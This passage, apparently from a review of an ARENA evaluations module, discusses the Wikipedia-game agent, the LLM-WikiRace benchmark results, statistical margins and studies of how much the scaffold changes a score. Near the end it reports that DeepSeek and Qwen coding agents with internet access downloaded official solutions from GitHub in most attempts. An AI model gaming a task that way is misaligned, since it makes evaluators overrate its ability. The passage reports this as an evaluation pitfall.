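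ARENA agrees that these areas need refinement, but notes that the evaluations week had the highest final confidence score of the three main technical weeks and that several of the critics explicitly wanted to keep it. It plans to add teaching support mainly on the harder days of the interpretability and reinforcement learning weeks, so it is unclear when the material on statistics will improve.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a post by a former participant and teaching assistant, makes the more basic objection that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with right answers and ready-made tests, while real research requires people to design experiments and make decisions without knowing the answer. The post proposes an optional week of research engineering training followed by four one-week research sprints, one of them on evaluations. Applicants would already have to know the existing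 exercises. In the comments, the author adds that strong participants could get most of the value of many notebooks by skimming them.

The objection applies to the first half of 3.4, where the learner builds an agent that either works or doesn't. It applies less to the second half, because there is no answer key for how well a given model could play the Wikipedia game. The lack of feedback that participants complained about is partly the uncertainty that the proposal calls for more of, but guidance on baselines and statistics would help learners deal with it.

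James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, replied that research sprints would be useful as a separate programme. He expected them to be more effective than the current four weeks if everyone had already done the exercises. But he doubted that enough people would apply, because people generally struggle to work through the material alone. He also thought that less structured work would need more teaching assistants. An organiser of ARBOx, a two-week programme based on ARENA's material, agreed that sprints should follow such courses, not replace them.

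Another former participant, who had enjoyed ARENA, sided with the proposal. They said that solving the exercises had not led to much better research, and that coding agents now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. Hindmarch and the proposal's author agreed that it is hard to measure whether sprints would work better. For 3.4, a learner can do both the exercises and a sprint by building the agent first and then spending a week turning it into an evaluation.

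### From a working agent to a benchmark

A learner who finishes 3.4 can watch an agent get from the Wikipedia page for Canada to the one for Monty Python. This shows that the program works and the model can win one game. To find out how often it would win other games, and whether a new prompt helps, the learner needs many games and a way to score them. LLM-WikiRace, the 2026 benchmark by Ziomek and colleagues, shows how to do this with nearly the same game.

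They began by keeping only a set of 549,232 articles in which a player can get from any article to any other. Without this step, some games would be impossible, and models would lose them through no fault of their own. Next, they calculated the shortest route between articles and sorted 450 games by its length:

- 200 easy games, with a shortest route of three or four steps
- 150 medium games, with five or six
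- 100 hard games, with seven or eight

A model wins if it reaches the target within 30 steps. For the games it wins, the benchmark also counts how many steps it took beyond the shortest route. These are the percentages of games won by some of the models:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
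| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 64.5 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

The four strongest models in the table win the easy games at similar rates, but Gemini 3.1 wins the hard ones almost twice as often as GPT-5. The easy games are better for telling small models apart. LLaMA 3 8B lost every hard game, so an evaluator testing whether a new prompt helped it would learn more from the easy ones.

The number of games limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. With 100 games, a score of 29% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. Gemini 3.1's lead of six points over Gemini 3 could therefore be luck, but its lead of 14 over GPT-5 probably isn't. Learners usually run far fewer games. If a learner's agent wins 10 of 20 games with the old prompt and 13 of 20 with the new one, that is little reason to prefer the new prompt, because chance alone often produces a difference of three games.

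As a human baseline, Ziomek and colleagues used games from a daily Wikipedia challenge that publishes its players' results. People won 98.5% of these games. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won them all, and on average needed at least one step fewer than the human players. However, these games were easier than even the benchmark's easy ones, and the human players saw every link on a page while the models saw at most 50. The results don't show how many of the hard games people would win, so 29% may or may not be a poor result by human standards.

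Ziomek and colleagues also conclude from the benchmark that the models plan well but replan badly. In 86% of hard games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited, and it won only 10% of those games. It won every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. It revisited a page in only 13% of easy games, and won 62% of those.

Loops may not have caused all these losses, because an agent that has already lost its way plays for longer and has more chances to revisit a page. The scaffold also kept only a list of the pages visited, so an evaluator would have to try better scaffolds, using the methods taught in 3.4, before treating the loops as a fixed limit of the models.

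Ziomek and colleagues tested two changes to the scaffold. In the first, they kept the best link on long pages but chose the others at random instead of by their distance from the target. Most models did about as well as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on medium games fell from 53% to 33%. The second change added a summary of the current article, which raised Apertus 8B's score on easy games from 41.5% to 46.5% but cut LLaMA 3 8B's score on medium games from 14% to 5.3%. A learner who finds a better prompt for one model can't assume that it will help another.

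All these scores are from early 2026 or before. The newest models in the paper are Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released much stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 29% reflects what the best model tested could do, and current models may do far better.

### A test that is too easy

The *Wikipedia Speedrun Benchmark*, an undated web page whose newest models are from late 2025, reports very different results for a similar game. Seven of its 12 agents, including ones built on GPT-5 mini and the much older GPT-4o mini, won 97.1% of their games within the 25-click limit.

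Each agent played 35 games, so 97.1% means 34 wins. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 94.3%, won one game fewer. The 12 agents lost 22 games between them, all on six pairs of articles. Nine agents failed to get from The Beatles to Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corporation. Every agent won on the other 29 pairs, so those pairs don't show which agent wins more often.

The page does include a useful baseline of three agents that use embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. These agents don't reason or write anything, and they cost nothing to run, yet they won between 89% and 94% of their games. Most of these games evidently require little more than judging well which titles are related. A learner whose agent wins nine games out of ten could add such a baseline before concluding that the model plans.

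The number of clicks separates the agents better than the win rate does. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 both won 34 games, but in those games GPT-5 mini averaged 3.4 clicks and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 6.2.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

The exercises in 3.4 assume that a better scaffold can raise a model's score. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) measures how much difference the choice of scaffold, or "harness", makes in programming. The researchers work at UC Berkeley and at Arena, a company that compares AI models and is unrelated to the ARENA bootcamp.

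The study ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use at work: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. Each of the 21 combinations attempted the same 30 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, three times each. Changing the scaffold hardly affected the success rate, but the cost of getting the same quality varied by up to a factor of five. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck within each one, but 30 tasks per benchmark is a small sample, so the study could have missed modest differences in success.

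Repeated runs matter because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared this variation with the effect of switching scaffolds. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, then reran many of the same combinations. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the result of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. They calculate that with so few tasks, an evaluator would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

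Liu and Han also had to discard some early runs. When the agents had internet access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub. A scorer that only checked whether the code worked would have counted these as successes.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did differ by more than chance. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two. Liu and Han link this to OpenCode not letting the model continue replies that reached the maximum length. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others. The gap can be larger on other kinds of work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 tasks in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code.

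Elicitation is still worthwhile for a learner despite these results, because most of the comparisons are between finished products that professionals have spent months improving, and a first agent may have much more basic faults. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing a fault like that in 3.4 could easily matter more than choosing between two good prompts.

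The benefit of a method also depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) varied the parts of one simple scaffold across four models. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mostly saved money. Managing the message history helped mainly by keeping it within the context window. A learner who sees no gain from adding written reasoning to a strong model may therefore have done the exercise correctly, and should check the cost as well as the number of wins.
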